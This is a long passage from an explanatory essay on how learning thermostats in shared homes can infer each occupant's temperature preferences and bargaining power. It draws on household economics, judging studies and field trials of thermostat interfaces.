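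People exaggerate less when the best tactic is hard to work out. Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five divide a budget among three projects, with the average of their proposals as the result. People mostly made extreme proposals when it was easy to work out which extreme would help them, but did so less often when it wasn't. With a thermostat, the direction is obvious, because a person who finds the learned temperature too warm should choose something colder.

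Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analyses 29,383 scores that judges gave in the sport. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's score was the average of all five judges' scores. Under that rule, judges scored skiers from their own country higher than the other judges did, by an average of 0.43 points out of 100 in men's events and 0.58 in women's. After the organisers began to drop the highest and lowest scores, the difference was −0.10 points for men and 0.21 for women, and it was no longer statistically significant in most of the paper's analyses.

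The judges' favouritism was small, and some of it may have been sincere, but it shrank when the scoring rule changed. This suggests that people in a real setting adjust what they report to how it will be used. Reputation may also have played a part, since the published results now mark the dropped scores, and a judge may not want to be seen to have given one. The remedy looked less promising in a laboratory study, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), where people kept exaggerating unless the rule dropped nearly all the extreme reports.

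None of this shows that people exaggerate to a learning thermostat. The building example from Zhang and colleagues comes from a theoretical paper with simulations, and the Berkeley data can't distinguish exaggeration from the wish to win. Extreme settings in a household log aren't enough evidence either, because they could come from a belief in the valve theory of heating. That belief, however, should produce the same settings when nobody else is at home.

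Housemates may also understate their preferences instead of exaggerating them. Suppose Ana's ideal is 20 °C and Ben's is 23 °C, but each gives up half a degree for the other's sake, so they choose 20.5 and 22.5 °C. A learner that assumes strategic behaviour with b = 0.25 would infer ideals of 21.2 and 21.8 °C. It would wrongly treat both people as selfish and estimate their disagreement at 0.6 °C instead of 3 °C.

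An auditor should therefore first assume that people choose the settings they actually want, and correct for exaggeration only if someone's settings become more extreme when another person's also count. If Ana chooses 20 °C in the weeks when Ben is away and 17 °C when he is back, the auditor has reason to correct her settings, but should not correct Ben's until they show the same change.

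## Separating what each person wants from how much say each has

Suppose a few months later Ana and Ben have stopped overriding each other, and the thermostat stays at 20.6 °C whenever they are both at home. That setting depends on what each wants and how much say each has, but the log records only the combined result. Economists have the same problem with household spending, because surveys usually record what a couple bought but not who wanted it.

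### One decision-maker or two

Economists traditionally used the unitary model, which treats a household as one person with one set of preferences. A learning thermostat that assumes it has one user makes the same simplification. *Rational Household Labor Supply* (Chiappori, 1988) instead treated the household as two people who reach Pareto-efficient decisions, meaning that no alternative would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Chiappori developed this approach further in a 1992 paper, and economists now call it the collective model.

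Such a household acts as if it were maximising

μ × Ana's utility + (1 − μ) × Ben's utility

where μ, a number between 0 and 1, is Ana's Pareto weight. Nobody in the household has to do this sum. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) describes the weights as the result of a "black box" bargaining process, about which the model makes no assumptions.

The weights can shift with each person's income and outside options, which are what each could expect if the two failed to agree. This is the essential difference between the models. Jayachandran and Voena (2025) note in *Women's Power in the Household*, a review of research on who decides in households, that a model with permanently fixed weights is still unitary. If nothing ever changed Ana's say, the household would behave like one person with a blend of the two tastes.

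### How the unitary model failed

If the unitary model is right, what a household buys depends on its total income but not on who receives it. Economists call this income pooling. It is hard to test because whatever determines who earns what may also affect how the household spends. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) used a British reform of the late 1970s that moved a large child allowance from husbands to wives. After the reform, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

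At the same time, the allowance changed from a tax credit to a direct payment, so the form of the money may explain part of the shift. Later work found no similar shift among married couples without children, so a general change in fashion or prices is a less likely explanation.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested a subtler prediction on Canadian spending surveys. If one person makes all the decisions, price effects should be symmetric, meaning that once we compensate the person for lost purchasing power, adding a penny to the price of tea should change their coffee purchases as much as adding a penny to the price of coffee changes their tea purchases. One-person households passed this test. Two-person households failed both this test and the income-pooling test, but their spending was consistent with the collective model. The comparison with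 people living alone is especially persuasive because a fault in the surveys would probably have affected both groups.

The case against the unitary model is stronger than the case for the collective one. *Distributional effects household models* shows that, over some ranges of income, partners who don't cooperate can also behave as if they pooled their income. A household that passes the pooling test may therefore be neither unitary nor cooperative. Efficiency can also be an easy condition to meet. For Ana and Ben, every setting from 20 to 23 °C is efficient, because any move within that range helps one and hurts the other. Only a settled temperature outside that range would count against the collective model.

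### Working out Ana's say

Suppose each person's utility is minus the squared distance from their ideal, as before. At the best setting s, the slope of the weighted sum is zero, so

μ(s − 20) + (1 − μ)(s − 23) = 0

which gives

s = μ × 20 + (1 − μ) × 23

The settled temperature is Ana's say times 20 plus Ben's say times 23. But a learner that observes only the 20.6 °C has one equation and three unknowns, the two ideals and the say. All of these households would settle on the same number:

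| Ana's ideal | Ben's ideal | Ana's say |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 23 °C | 0.8 |
| 20 °C | 21.2 °C | 0.5 |
| 18.2 °C | 23 °C | 0.5 |
| 20 °C | 26 °C | 0.9 |
| 20.6 °C | Any | 1 |

Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006) dealt with the equivalent problem for couples in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*. Couples' spending can show how the division between partners changes, but not what that division is, so the researchers combined surveys of 1,610 Canadian couples with surveys of 1,393 single women and 1,574 single men. They used the single people's spending to estimate what men and women each want, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched what couples bought, after allowing for the savings from sharing.

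In a typical couple, the wife's share of the mixture was 0.65. A simpler estimate based only on clothing gave 0.55. Browning and colleagues warn that 0.65 would be implausibly high as a share of private goods. The figure mainly means that couples' spending looked more like single women's than single men's.

Ana and Ben don't have to live apart to provide this kind of data. If Ana chooses 20 °C on days when Ben is away, and Ben chooses 23 °C on days when she is away, the equation has only one unknown left:

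Ana's say = (23 − 20.6) / (23 − 20) = 0.8

Learning each person's ideal temperature from changes made while they are home alone requires a record of who was at home, but not of who made each override. A change made when only Ben is in must be his, unless Ana is using the app from somewhere else. Even if Ben hides the disagreement from Ana by waiting until she goes out to choose 23 °C, the learner can infer his ideal from that change.

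The estimate of each person's say is more precise when people disagree more. An error of a quarter of a degree in the joint setting changes the estimate of Ana's say by about 0.08 when the two ideals are three degrees apart, but would change it by 0.25 if they were one degree apart.

### When days alone mislead

The calculation assumes that people want the same temperature alone as together. But Ben might settle for 22 °C when he is alone because he thinks it wasteful to heat the whole house for one person. The learner would then use 22 °C as his ideal and estimate Ana's say at 0.7. Browning and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because in their model a change of taste after marriage can affect a couple's spending in exactly the same way as the savings from sharing.

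Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested the assumption that single people and people in couples have the same range of preferences. Hubner checked whether a couple's purchases could be explained as an efficient compromise if each partner had the preferences of some single person. If too few such matches exist to account for the population, the assumption fails.

The assumption failed clearly in Dutch data on 605 couples and 463 single people. The Russian and Spanish evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main results, Hubner rejected the assumption at the 5% level in two of ten combinations of years for Russia and four of ten combinations of quarters for Spain. The Spanish samples each included at most 15 single people. Hubner attributes the other results to small samples and prices that hardly varied.

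A rejection could mean that living with someone changes what people want, or that people with certain tastes are more likely to find a partner. Only the first explanation could apply to Ana's days alone, since she is the same person on Monday and Tuesday. Hubner's data cover food, clothing and recreation, so they don't show how much living together affects the temperature people like. An auditor could ask Ana and Ben whether they heat the house differently when they're alone.

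The reason for an absence matters too. Suppose Ana likes 19 °C after exercise and 20 °C otherwise, and Ben goes out on the evenings when she exercises because he can't stand the cold. The learner would then see Ana alone only when she wants 19 °C. It would estimate her say as (23 − 20.6) / (23 − 19), or 0.6, when it is really 0.8 on the evenings they spend together. Absences for work trips and visits to relatives are better evidence, as long as their dates are unrelated to the heating.

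### Say and strength of preference

Even when both ideals are known, 0.8 measures power only if being a degree away from their ideals bothers Ana and Ben equally. Suppose Ana's discomfort is k times the squared distance from her ideal, while Ben's is the squared distance from his. The settled temperature then determines only the product of k and the ratio of Ana's Pareto weight to Ben's, which has to be 4 to give 20.6 °C.

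| How much Ana minds, compared with Ben | Ratio of Pareto weights, Ana to Ben | Ana's Pareto weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Equally | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| A quarter as much | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

In the top row, two people with equal power sensibly give more weight to the one who suffers more. In the bottom row, Ana gets her way although Ben suffers more. We can't tell these cases apart by observing more days when only one person is present, because Ana chooses 20 °C when she is alone, whatever k is.

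Browning and colleagues recognised that a Pareto weight depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each person's utility, so they preferred to measure each partner's share of the household's resources, which doesn't depend on that choice. This works best for things people can divide, such as food and clothes, but Ana and Ben can't divide the temperature of a room they are both in.

Another approach is to express both people's utility in a common unit. *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption* (2026), which studies how couples should invest, divides each spouse's Pareto weight by how much that spouse would gain from a little extra wealth. Applying this to the thermostat would require knowing how much Ana and Ben would each pay for a one-degree change. The log doesn't record that, and a richer person might pay more to avoid the same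 discomfort.

Time at home can also look like power. Browning and colleagues point out that a spouse who stays at home uses more of the household's heating than one who goes out to work. Suppose Ana and Ben left the thermostat at one setting for the whole fortnight, with Ana at home for 24 periods and Ben for 8. If they counted every person's discomfort in every period equally, they would choose

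(24 × 20 + 8 × 23) / 32 = 20.75 °C

A learner would read this as a say of 0.75 for Ana, although neither person has any advantage over the other.

Affection has a similar effect. Jayachandran and Voena explain that when family members care about each other, a person's Pareto weight reflects both that person's power and the others' concern for them. If Ben cared about Ana's comfort as much as his own, and she cared only about hers, a weight of 0.75 on her wishes would be enough to produce 20.6 °C.

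### Events that shift a person's say

Economists also look for distribution factors, which change people's bargaining position without changing what they want or what the household can afford. *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply* uses divorce laws and the ratio of men to women among potential partners. In *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) worked out what researchers can learn from these factors when prices don't vary, as is usual in a thermostat log.

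| Event | How it could raise Ben's say | What else it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gets a better-paid job | He contributes more and has better alternatives | His hours at home and how much heating the household can afford |
| Ben gets his own app account | He can change the setting from anywhere | The effort of making a change |
| Ben starts paying the bill | He can object to how the money is spent | His ideal, since warmth now costs him more |

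The app account is the best of these because it is the least likely to affect how warm Ben wants to be. Days alone can help check the others. Suppose the joint setting rises from 20.6 to 21.2 °C after Ben changes jobs, but when alone, Ana still chooses 20 °C and Ben still chooses 23 °C. Ana's say has then fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Without the days alone, the learner could not rule out a change in Ben's ideal. Even given that the ideals had stayed the same, it could infer only that his say had risen, not by how much.

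It is unclear how strongly income affects say. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found that spending on each partner in childless Canadian couples depended significantly on their relative incomes. But in the 2006 study that used data on single people, the wife's share rose only from 0.65 to 0.66 as her part of the couple's income rose from a quarter to three quarters.

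A change of job may also take time to affect how much say each person has. In *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) compared three accounts of how couples divide power, using data on pay and working hours in 15 European countries from 2005 to 2019. Under full commitment, couples fix the division when they marry, and later pay rises don't affect it. Under no commitment, they renegotiate constantly, and only present circumstances matter. Under limited commitment, they keep the existing division until one of them would be better off leaving, and then adjust it just enough to make that person stay. Past pay rises can therefore have lasting effects on the division.

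The researchers rejected both full commitment and no commitment in all but four countries. They could not reject limited commitment in any country, except marginally in Greece. If the same pattern holds for thermostats, Ben's new job might leave the temperature unchanged for a long time, and an auditor who checked only the following month would wrongly conclude that the job had made no difference.

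### Settled households and open contests

Few people would leave home over the heating. If they can't agree on a thermostat setting, they are more likely to go back to overriding each other. Jayachandran and Voena describe a bargaining model of this kind, called separate spheres, in which a couple who fail to agree stay together but stop cooperating.

Suppose an open contest would leave the room at 20 °C for 90% of the time and at 23 °C for the rest. Ana's average cost would be 0.1 × 3², or 0.9, and Ben's would be 0.9 × 3², or 8.1. In the standard Nash bargaining model, two equally skilled negotiators choose the setting that maximises the product of their gains over the contest:

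(0.9 − (s − 20)²) × (8.1 − (23 − s)²)

The answer is about 20.6 °C, where Ana's loss is about 0.4 and Ben's is about 5.8. Both are better off than if they had kept overriding each other. The table gives results for other contests.

| Time the contest would leave the room at 20 °C | Agreed setting | Ana's say |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.5 °C | 0.5 |
| 80% | 20.9 °C | 0.7 |
| 90% | 20.6 °C | 0.8 |

In every row, Ana and Ben have the same ideals, mind discomfort equally and negotiate equally well. Ana's say differs only because of how well she would do in a contest.

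The example also shows why the collective model suits a settled household better than one whose members keep overriding each other. The model assumes an efficient outcome, but a room that swings between 20 and 23 °C is worse for both people than a steady temperature in between, and exaggerated settings make both even less comfortable. A learner can still apply the formula to the original 16 overrides, which average 20.75 °C, and get a say of 0.75 for Ana, but that is just her share of the overrides. An auditor should use only joint settings that lasted while both people were at home and able to change them.

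Even people in a calm household may have bargained without full information. *Private Information in the Family* (2026) reports that in 40% of Dutch couples, at least one partner lacked full knowledge of the other's income. *Show You the Money* (Hoel, Jain and Singh, 2026) reports that 36% of wives and 26% of husbands in a Kenyan study would give up money to hide their earnings, although 20% of wives and 31% of husbands would pay to reveal them. A thermostat's setting is easier to see than a bank balance, but Ben can still hide how cold he is. If Ana believes his ideal is 21.2 °C, she will think 20.6 °C is an even split.

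### Whether a machine should preserve the division

A say of 0.8 describes how Ana and Ben's household works, but it isn't a reason for a machine to keep the household that way. Efficiency isn't a reason either, since the collective model allows any weights. If Ben never dared to touch the thermostat and it stayed at 20 °C all year, the outcome would still be efficient, with a say of 1 for Ana.

In the bargaining example, Ana's weight was 0.8 only because she would win a contest nine times out of ten. A learner that adopted this weight would favour her because she could have got her way by persisting. Power can have much worse sources than persistence. Jayachandran and Voena's review of low- and middle-income countries links women's lack of say to restrictive property laws, limited rights to divorce and acceptance of partner violence. A learner that copied the weights in such a household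 would carry out the wishes of whoever the others feared.

Copying the division could also make it persist after its cause is gone. Suppose Ben gets an app account and could now compete with Ana on roughly equal terms. If the thermostat has already scheduled 20.6 °C, he has to override it every evening to get any other temperature, while Ana can leave it alone.

However, Ana and Ben may have agreed on 20.6 °C for reasons the learner can't observe. Ben may have taken the larger bedroom in exchange for a cooler house, or Ana may have a medical condition that heat makes worse. Couples rely on such agreements, and Chiappori and colleagues note that partners can't share risks or invest in children without some commitment. In the bedroom case, if the learner raised the setting to 21.5 °C for the sake of equality, Ana would lose her half of the bargain while Ben kept the larger bedroom.

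That is a good argument against imposing an even split, but a weaker one for keeping the weight at 0.8. A setting of 20.6 °C could result from a fair exchange or from Ben giving up, and the European evidence suggests that couples revise even real agreements when circumstances change. Choosing which weights a machine should use is a separate decision that depends partly on whether there was an agreement. Ana and Ben could say whether there was, though Ben may answer differently when Ana is present.

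## Asking people what an override meant

A log can't show why Ana and Ben settled on 20.6 °C, but they could explain it if asked. Researchers can also change the setpoint and see how people react.

| Method | What it could add to the log | What it costs people | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an override as an exception | Which changes to leave out of the schedule | One tap, if they remember | A considerate person may mark everything as an exception |
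| Choosing a reason from a short list | Why the change happened | One tap per override | Few people will choose "to undo my partner's change" |
| Choosing a named profile | Who made the change | One tap per override | People may make changes for each other or use the wrong name |
| Accepting or refusing a proposed schedule | Whether a whole pattern of settings is acceptable | A few minutes now and then | One person may answer for everyone |
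| Reporting comfort separately | How people feel when they leave the thermostat alone | Many short answers | Comfortable people may not bother to report |
| Small planned changes of setpoint | Which temperatures people put up with | Some discomfort | People who hold back look as if they don't mind |

### Marking exceptions

Yang and Newman proposed letting people mark a change as an exception, so that the thermostat doesn't learn from it. The family who turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter could have marked that change as an exception.

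Researchers from Southampton and Zurich tested something similar in a trial mainly about how people trade warmth against cost. *It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) reports that 30 UK households used one of three experimental thermostats for four weeks in early 2015. The price of heating changed every half-hour, and each household had a £100 budget and kept whatever it didn't spend. Ten households set a temperature for each price by hand. The other twenty had thermostats that learned from the households' changes, using a method from *An Active Learning Approach to Home Heating in the Smart Grid* (Shann and Seuken, 2013). A companion paper, *Save Money or Feel Cozy?* (Shann, Alan and colleagues, 2017), evaluates the learning thermostat.

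All three designs had a boost button that turned the heating on for an hour. The learning algorithm ignored it because the researchers meant it to mark exceptions. Households with the two learning designs pressed it an average of 7 and 14 times in the month, and changed the setpoint from the main screen an average of 13 and 19 times.

The button did not always mark an exception to what people liked, though. Some participants pressed it on very cold mornings, and others because heating was cheap at that moment. It also worked only for requesting more heat. If Ben used a boost button for all four of his changes, a learner that ignored them would average only Ana's 12 overrides, and the result would fall from 20.75 to 20 °C. Ana would have no equivalent button for a cooler room. A fairer design would let people mark changes in both directions and keep the marked changes in the log, so an auditor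 could see that Ben had marked the same kind of change as an exception four times in a fortnight.

People also need to know what the thermostat will learn if they don't mark a change. Households with a learning thermostat pressed a button labelled "save and learn" to register a new temperature. Most of those who had an opinion understood that the thermostat linked temperatures to prices. Some thought it learned the times and days of their changes, and three had never thought about it. Someone who believed it learned times might mark a change as an exception because it came at an unusual hour, even though the algorithm didn't use the time of day.

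Alan and colleagues interviewed 26 of the households. In most, they spoke only to the person who had signed the consent form, though some partners joined in. Each thermostat built a single model of "the user", but almost every household had more than one member. One participant with a learning thermostat described her home as three adults leading separate lives. A settings page listed past temperatures and the prices at the time, so people could look up what someone else in the home had chosen, but the page did not list names.

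### "Just now, or usually?"

An exception button works only if people remember to press it. A thermostat could instead ask whether an override is a one-time exception or a lasting preference. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a coding assistant that tells the two apart from the user's wording. If someone who normally wants concise answers writes "be detailed this time", the assistant applies that to the current task and leaves the stored preference unchanged. It makes a lasting change only if the user's own words support one. A thermostat would have to ask because turning a dial gives it no wording to interpret.

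Suppose someone changes Ana and Ben's thermostat to 23 °C and the screen asks, "Just now, or usually?"

| What is behind the change | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| Ben likes 23 °C most evenings | Usually |
| Someone has just had a bath | Just now |
| A guest feels the cold | Just now |
| Ana always warms the house before Ben gets home | Usually |
| Ben is undoing Ana's change to 20 °C | Either |

The answer separates passing wishes from lasting ones, which the log alone can't do. It doesn't show whose wish it is, since Ana could honestly answer "usually" about a temperature she dislikes. It also doesn't show whether the override is part of a contest between users. Ben might answer "just now" because he only touches the thermostat after Ana has turned it down, or "usually" because he would always rather have 23 °C. Neither answer shows how much he minds the lower temperature.

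More specific replies would help with some of this. *Vision* (2026), a paper on home and office assistants that act unprompted, suggests replies such as "only when I am alone". It also proposes matching the question to the information the assistant lacks. If a person's general preference is missing, the assistant asks what they usually want. If the preference is known but the situation is unclear, it asks about the situation. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it waits. When one person's preference is missing, the assistant might ask that person directly. In Ana and Ben's home, it would ask Ben, because there are only four overrides to 23 °C.

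Even a well-chosen question may not get an honest answer. Suppose the learner has correctly identified Ben as the person who made the change, and assigns equal probability to his wish being lasting or passing. The table shows what the learner should infer from his answer if he is honest but sometimes taps the wrong button, if he plays down his wishes because Ana is watching, and if he exaggerates to influence the schedule. The percentages for how he answers are assumptions.

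| How Ben answers | Chance he answers "usually" if the wish is lasting | Chance if it is passing | Probability it is lasting after "usually" | Probability after "just now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Playing it down | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Exaggerating | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

If Ben is playing down his wishes, "just now" means very little, because he gives that answer most of the time whatever he wants. "Usually" is still fairly convincing, because he said it in front of Ana. If he is exaggerating, "usually" means very little and "just now" is the answer to believe. The learner can't tell from one answer which row applies, but it could compare Ben's answers at the wall with those he gives privately on his phone. *smartSDH*, a 2020 study, tackled exaggeration differently. It asked a building's occupants for their preferences and used the answers to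 allocate rewards, aiming to make honesty worthwhile.

Asking is worthwhile only if the answer saves people more trouble than the question causes. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a rule in which OpenAI tells its AI models to weigh how much trouble a wrong assumption could cause, and notes that trivial questions can waste people's time. When a question is trivial, it may be better to state an assumption that the user can correct.

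Suppose a wrong guess about Ben leads to four extra overrides, and answering a question is as much trouble for him as making an override. Without asking, the learner is wrong half the time, which leads to two extra overrides on average. An honest answer reduces the error rate to 10% and saves 1.6 overrides, so the question is worth asking. If Ben plays down his wishes, the error rate is still 40% and the answer saves only 0.4 of an override. If he exaggerates, it saves 0.3. Both savings are smaller than the one override's worth of trouble it takes him to answer, so in those cases the question isn't worth asking.

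Asking after every override would mean 16 questions in the fortnight, 12 of them for Ana. The thermostat could instead ask once about each cluster of settings, for a total of two questions. It should ask about changes in both directions, unlike the Californian thermostats, which asked only about energy-saving ones. People could also choose how often it contacts them. *People's Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems* (Alan, 2016) describes a six-week trial in which 12 households could change how often a program for switching energy tariffs sent them reports.

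Some questions will go unanswered. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) points out that a person who ignores an assistant's suggestion may be uninterested, but may also be busy, on the move or with other people. Ben might ignore a question because Ana is sitting next to him. The learner should treat an ignored question as a missing answer, not as "just now".

Asking can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with a chatbot, with or without clarifying questions. People who got the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the chatbot's responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in the part of the decision a question had covered. If a thermostat's questions have a similar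 effect, Ben may be less likely to correct a bad schedule after answering a question about it, and his silence would be weaker evidence that he approves.

### Proposing a schedule

A system can propose a complete schedule instead of asking about single changes. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty et al., 2016) describes a 12-week summer trial of a system called ThermoCoach in 36 homes, all with Nest thermostats. ThermoCoach used sensors to estimate when each home was empty. It then emailed 13 of the homes three alternatives to their current schedule, which differed in savings and expected comfort, and asked for a reply within 48 hours. People could activate a schedule with one click or edit it first.

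Eight of the 13 homes adopted a new schedule and five didn't. Some people thought the suggested temperatures were too warm for their pets or for sleeping. Two participants said they had been too busy, and one of them didn't remember getting the email. A refusal is therefore more informative if the system also asks for a reason.

Acceptance was not entirely reliable either. Liz, a participant, accepted a schedule without realising that it let the house reach 83 °F (28 °C) at times. Whenever she noticed that setting, she turned it down, but she didn't think to check the schedule. A learner that gave her acceptance more weight than her overrides would have kept a schedule she didn't want. She suggested that the system email people again if they keep overriding a schedule they have accepted.

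The proposals also influenced what people did. Six of the homes that received them had previously kept one temperature all day, and all six adopted a schedule that let the house get warmer at times. Nine similar homes received no proposals, and none of them changed their schedule. ThermoCoach was meant to change behavior, but this influence means that accepting a proposal reflects the options offered as well as the person's existing preferences.

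Yang and colleagues interviewed all the adults in a home when they could, but the proposal needed only one reply per home. The person who replied sometimes had to guess what suited the others. Amy chose the most comfortable option for her husband, who was at home with an injury. Patrick chose the option with the largest saving, then had to change it because his wife came home and found the house too warm. Other people could see the new schedule on the thermostat, but the reply didn't record whether they agreed.

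It would be better to send Ana and Ben each the same options privately. Both might accept 21.5 °C as a compromise, although neither would choose it when alone, and overrides rarely reveal what people would settle for.

Some designs show people how a setting affects the rest of the household. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Reef*, asked 11 people to try 15 mock-ups of thermostat screens, one of which displayed each household member's predicted comfort. Participants acted out short scenes with the mock-ups instead of living with them, so we don't know how such a display would affect an argument at home. It might prompt Ana to make allowances for Ben, or let her dispute whether he is really cold.

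### Reporting comfort without changing the temperature

People can also say how they feel without touching the thermostat. *ThermoKiosk* (Clear, Mitchell Finnigan and colleagues, 2018) tried this for three weeks in an open-plan office of 26 people at a UK university. The staff had complained about the temperature for over a year. Managers had recently given them manual control of the heating and cooling, and one occupant described colleagues regularly changing the setting back and forth.

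The researchers placed four small boxes around the room, each with five buttons for different degrees of comfort, such as "I'm a bit cold". Pressing a button did not change the temperature. Screens above the two control panels showed how many people had pressed each button in the past hour. The boxes recorded 629 presses, and people pressed the buttons less often as the weeks passed. Clear and colleagues then interviewed 14 of the occupants and two managers.

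Several people in the same room used the system, and they had to answer in front of each other. It stored no names, but colleagues could see who walked up to a box, and some commented on it. One occupant thought this made people reluctant to press a button. Another thought that some people were "watering down their feelings" so as not to seem like the one who always complained. But this second occupant, who had only recently joined the office, also said that without the boxes they might have kept quiet and put up with the discomfort.

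The reports were hard to turn into a temperature. Most of the "freezing" presses came when the room was at its warmest, including 25 when it was between 24 and 24.5 °C. The managers concluded that people felt cold as soon as someone switched on the cooling, regardless of the actual temperature. A learner that interpreted the presses literally would have tried to heat an already warm office. The presses also under-represented comfortable people, since one occupant said she didn't think of pressing a button when she was fine.

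The trial also changed the behaviour it was recording. Occupants reported that colleagues had begun asking each other before changing the controls, so a log from those three weeks wouldn't show what people did before the boxes arrived.

Regular surveys avoid some of these problems. Barthelmes (2021) sent 31 people in an open-plan office a short online survey at 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. every working day, in two-week rounds. They answered on their own screens, and none of them had access to the thermostat. Like the phone surveys by Pathak and colleagues, this method reaches people with no complaint, but it is more work, with about 20 surveys per person in each round.

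Privacy from colleagues matters because some people won't complain in public. Von Frankenberg (2021), in *Towards Resolving Thermal Comfort Conflicts in Shared Spaces*, surveyed 100 people who shared spaces and found that 46% had at least one disagreement about temperature a month. One respondent felt uncomfortable complaining because of a low position in the company. Four respondents kept quiet about their own discomfort if they thought a change would make others unhappy. The survey gathered individual accounts without showing people each other's answers, but it didn't compare the accounts of people who shared a room.

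Von Frankenberg also proposed TREATI, a system that looks for the causes of a conflict before choosing a temperature. In one invented example, six people in an office vote for a warmer room and two, including the boss, vote for a cooler one. The system finds that the sun is shining on the boss's back, and proposes raising the temperature, closing the blinds beside the boss and turning on a desk fan for the other person who voted for a cooler room. In Ana and Ben's home, a similar system might find that Ben's chair is in a draught and that he doesn't need 23 °C.

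Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real office. *Rationale Management for Event-Based Arbitration of Thermal Quality in Shared Spaces* (von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff, 2022), the same author's doctoral dissertation, reports that TREATI did better than two conventional control methods on comfort, fairness and energy, but only in simulation. A simulation can't show whether office workers would vote honestly in front of their boss.

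### Changing the setpoint on purpose

A planned change can show what people tolerate without relying on what they say. In a trial between January and April 2025, the energy supplier OVO and the charity Nesta remotely changed the setpoints of 58 UK homes with heat pumps. They raised each setpoint by 1 °C to preheat the home, then lowered it to 1 °C below the usual level during peak demand on weekday afternoons. Nesta's *The future of heat* reports that many participants did not notice.

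That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that they would accept a room 1 °C cooler. A preheated home cools gradually, so the room temperature may have fallen much less than the setpoint did. Anyone using this method should measure the room temperature too.

Blonz and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in and around Toronto, with more than 2,100 participants (Georgia Tech, 2024). They randomly encouraged households to switch on an Ecobee thermostat feature designed to save money on air conditioning by letting the home get warmer when electricity was most expensive. People rarely overrode the feature when it made them uncomfortable, which the researchers interpret as willingness to accept a little discomfort to save money.

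In a shared home, the person who saves money may not be the one who is uncomfortable. Blonz and colleagues found that the feature raised indoor temperatures mainly for customers who were typically at home during the day. If one partner pays the bill and goes out to work, the other may sit in the heat. A low number of overrides doesn't show that the partner at home accepted the discomfort.

If Ana and Ben agreed, their thermostat could start some evenings at 20.5 °C and others at 22.5 °C, chosen at random. The lower setting is within Ana's comfort band but 1.5 °C below Ben's, and the higher one is within Ben's but 1.5 °C above Ana's. Because the starting temperature is random, the first override of the evening can't be a reaction to a setting the other person has just chosen.

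Suppose Ana and Ben try each temperature for eight evenings, and both are home the whole time. Ana turns the heating down on four of the warm evenings, and Ben never turns it up on the cool ones, when it is set to 20.5 °C. Judging by the overrides alone, Ben doesn't seem to mind 20.5 °C. But if he privately reports feeling cold on six of the cool evenings and none of the warm ones, the temperature does bother him, and something else is keeping him from changing it.

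## Choosing a setting and checking its effect on the contest

Suppose the learner has correctly inferred that Ana's ideal is 20 °C and Ben's is 23 °C. It still has to choose a temperature, and the log can't show which one is right. Someone has to pick a rule for combining the two ideals and then check whether the resulting temperature is better for Ana and Ben.

Many learners already apply such a rule, though nobody thought of it as one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that developers of language models often reduce several annotators' choices to the majority choice before training, and treat the rest as noise. Doing this to Ana and Ben's log would turn a 12 to 4 split into a unanimous vote for 20 °C.

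### Comparing the rules

The table shows what several rules would give Ana and Ben when both are at home. Each distance is how far the setting is outside that person's comfort band, averaged over time.

| Rule | Setting | Time comfortable (Ana, Ben) | Average distance outside band (Ana, Ben) | Does exaggerating help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ideals | 21.5 °C | 0%, 0% | 0.5 °C, 0.5 °C | Yes |
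| Alternate days at each ideal | 20 °C, then 23 °C | 50%, 50% | 1 °C, 1 °C | No |
| Median with a fixed third value of 21 °C | 21 °C | 100%, 0% | 0 °C, 1 °C | No |
| Separate zones | 20 °C in hers, 23 °C in his | 100%, 100% while apart | 0 °C, 0 °C while apart | No |
| Ana and Ben decide | Whatever they agree | Depends | Depends | Depends how they bargain |

If they have to share a room, the best rule depends on the measure. The average keeps the worse-off person closest to comfort, but nobody is ever comfortable, so both always have a reason to override. Taking turns gives each of them comfortable days but leaves them two degrees outside their band on the other days.

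*Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) proposes a rule for shared rooms that has the same weakness as averaging. Each person who feels cold counts as +1 and each who feels hot as −1, and the controller looks for temperatures where the total is zero. The paper notes that this total differs from the number of uncomfortable people. In its example, two users are cold, one is hot and one is comfortable, so the total is 1 although three people are uncomfortable. For Ana and Ben, the total is zero only between 21 and 22 °C, where she is too hot and he is too cold.

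They could take turns with less discomfort by alternating between 21 and 22 °C. Each setting is at the edge of one person's comfort band and a degree outside the other's, so each person would be comfortable half the time. On average, each would be half a degree outside their band, the same as with the 21.5 °C compromise, which leaves both uncomfortable every day. But this schedule depends on where people say their comfort bands end, so Ana could get 20 °C on her days by saying that was the warmest she could bear.

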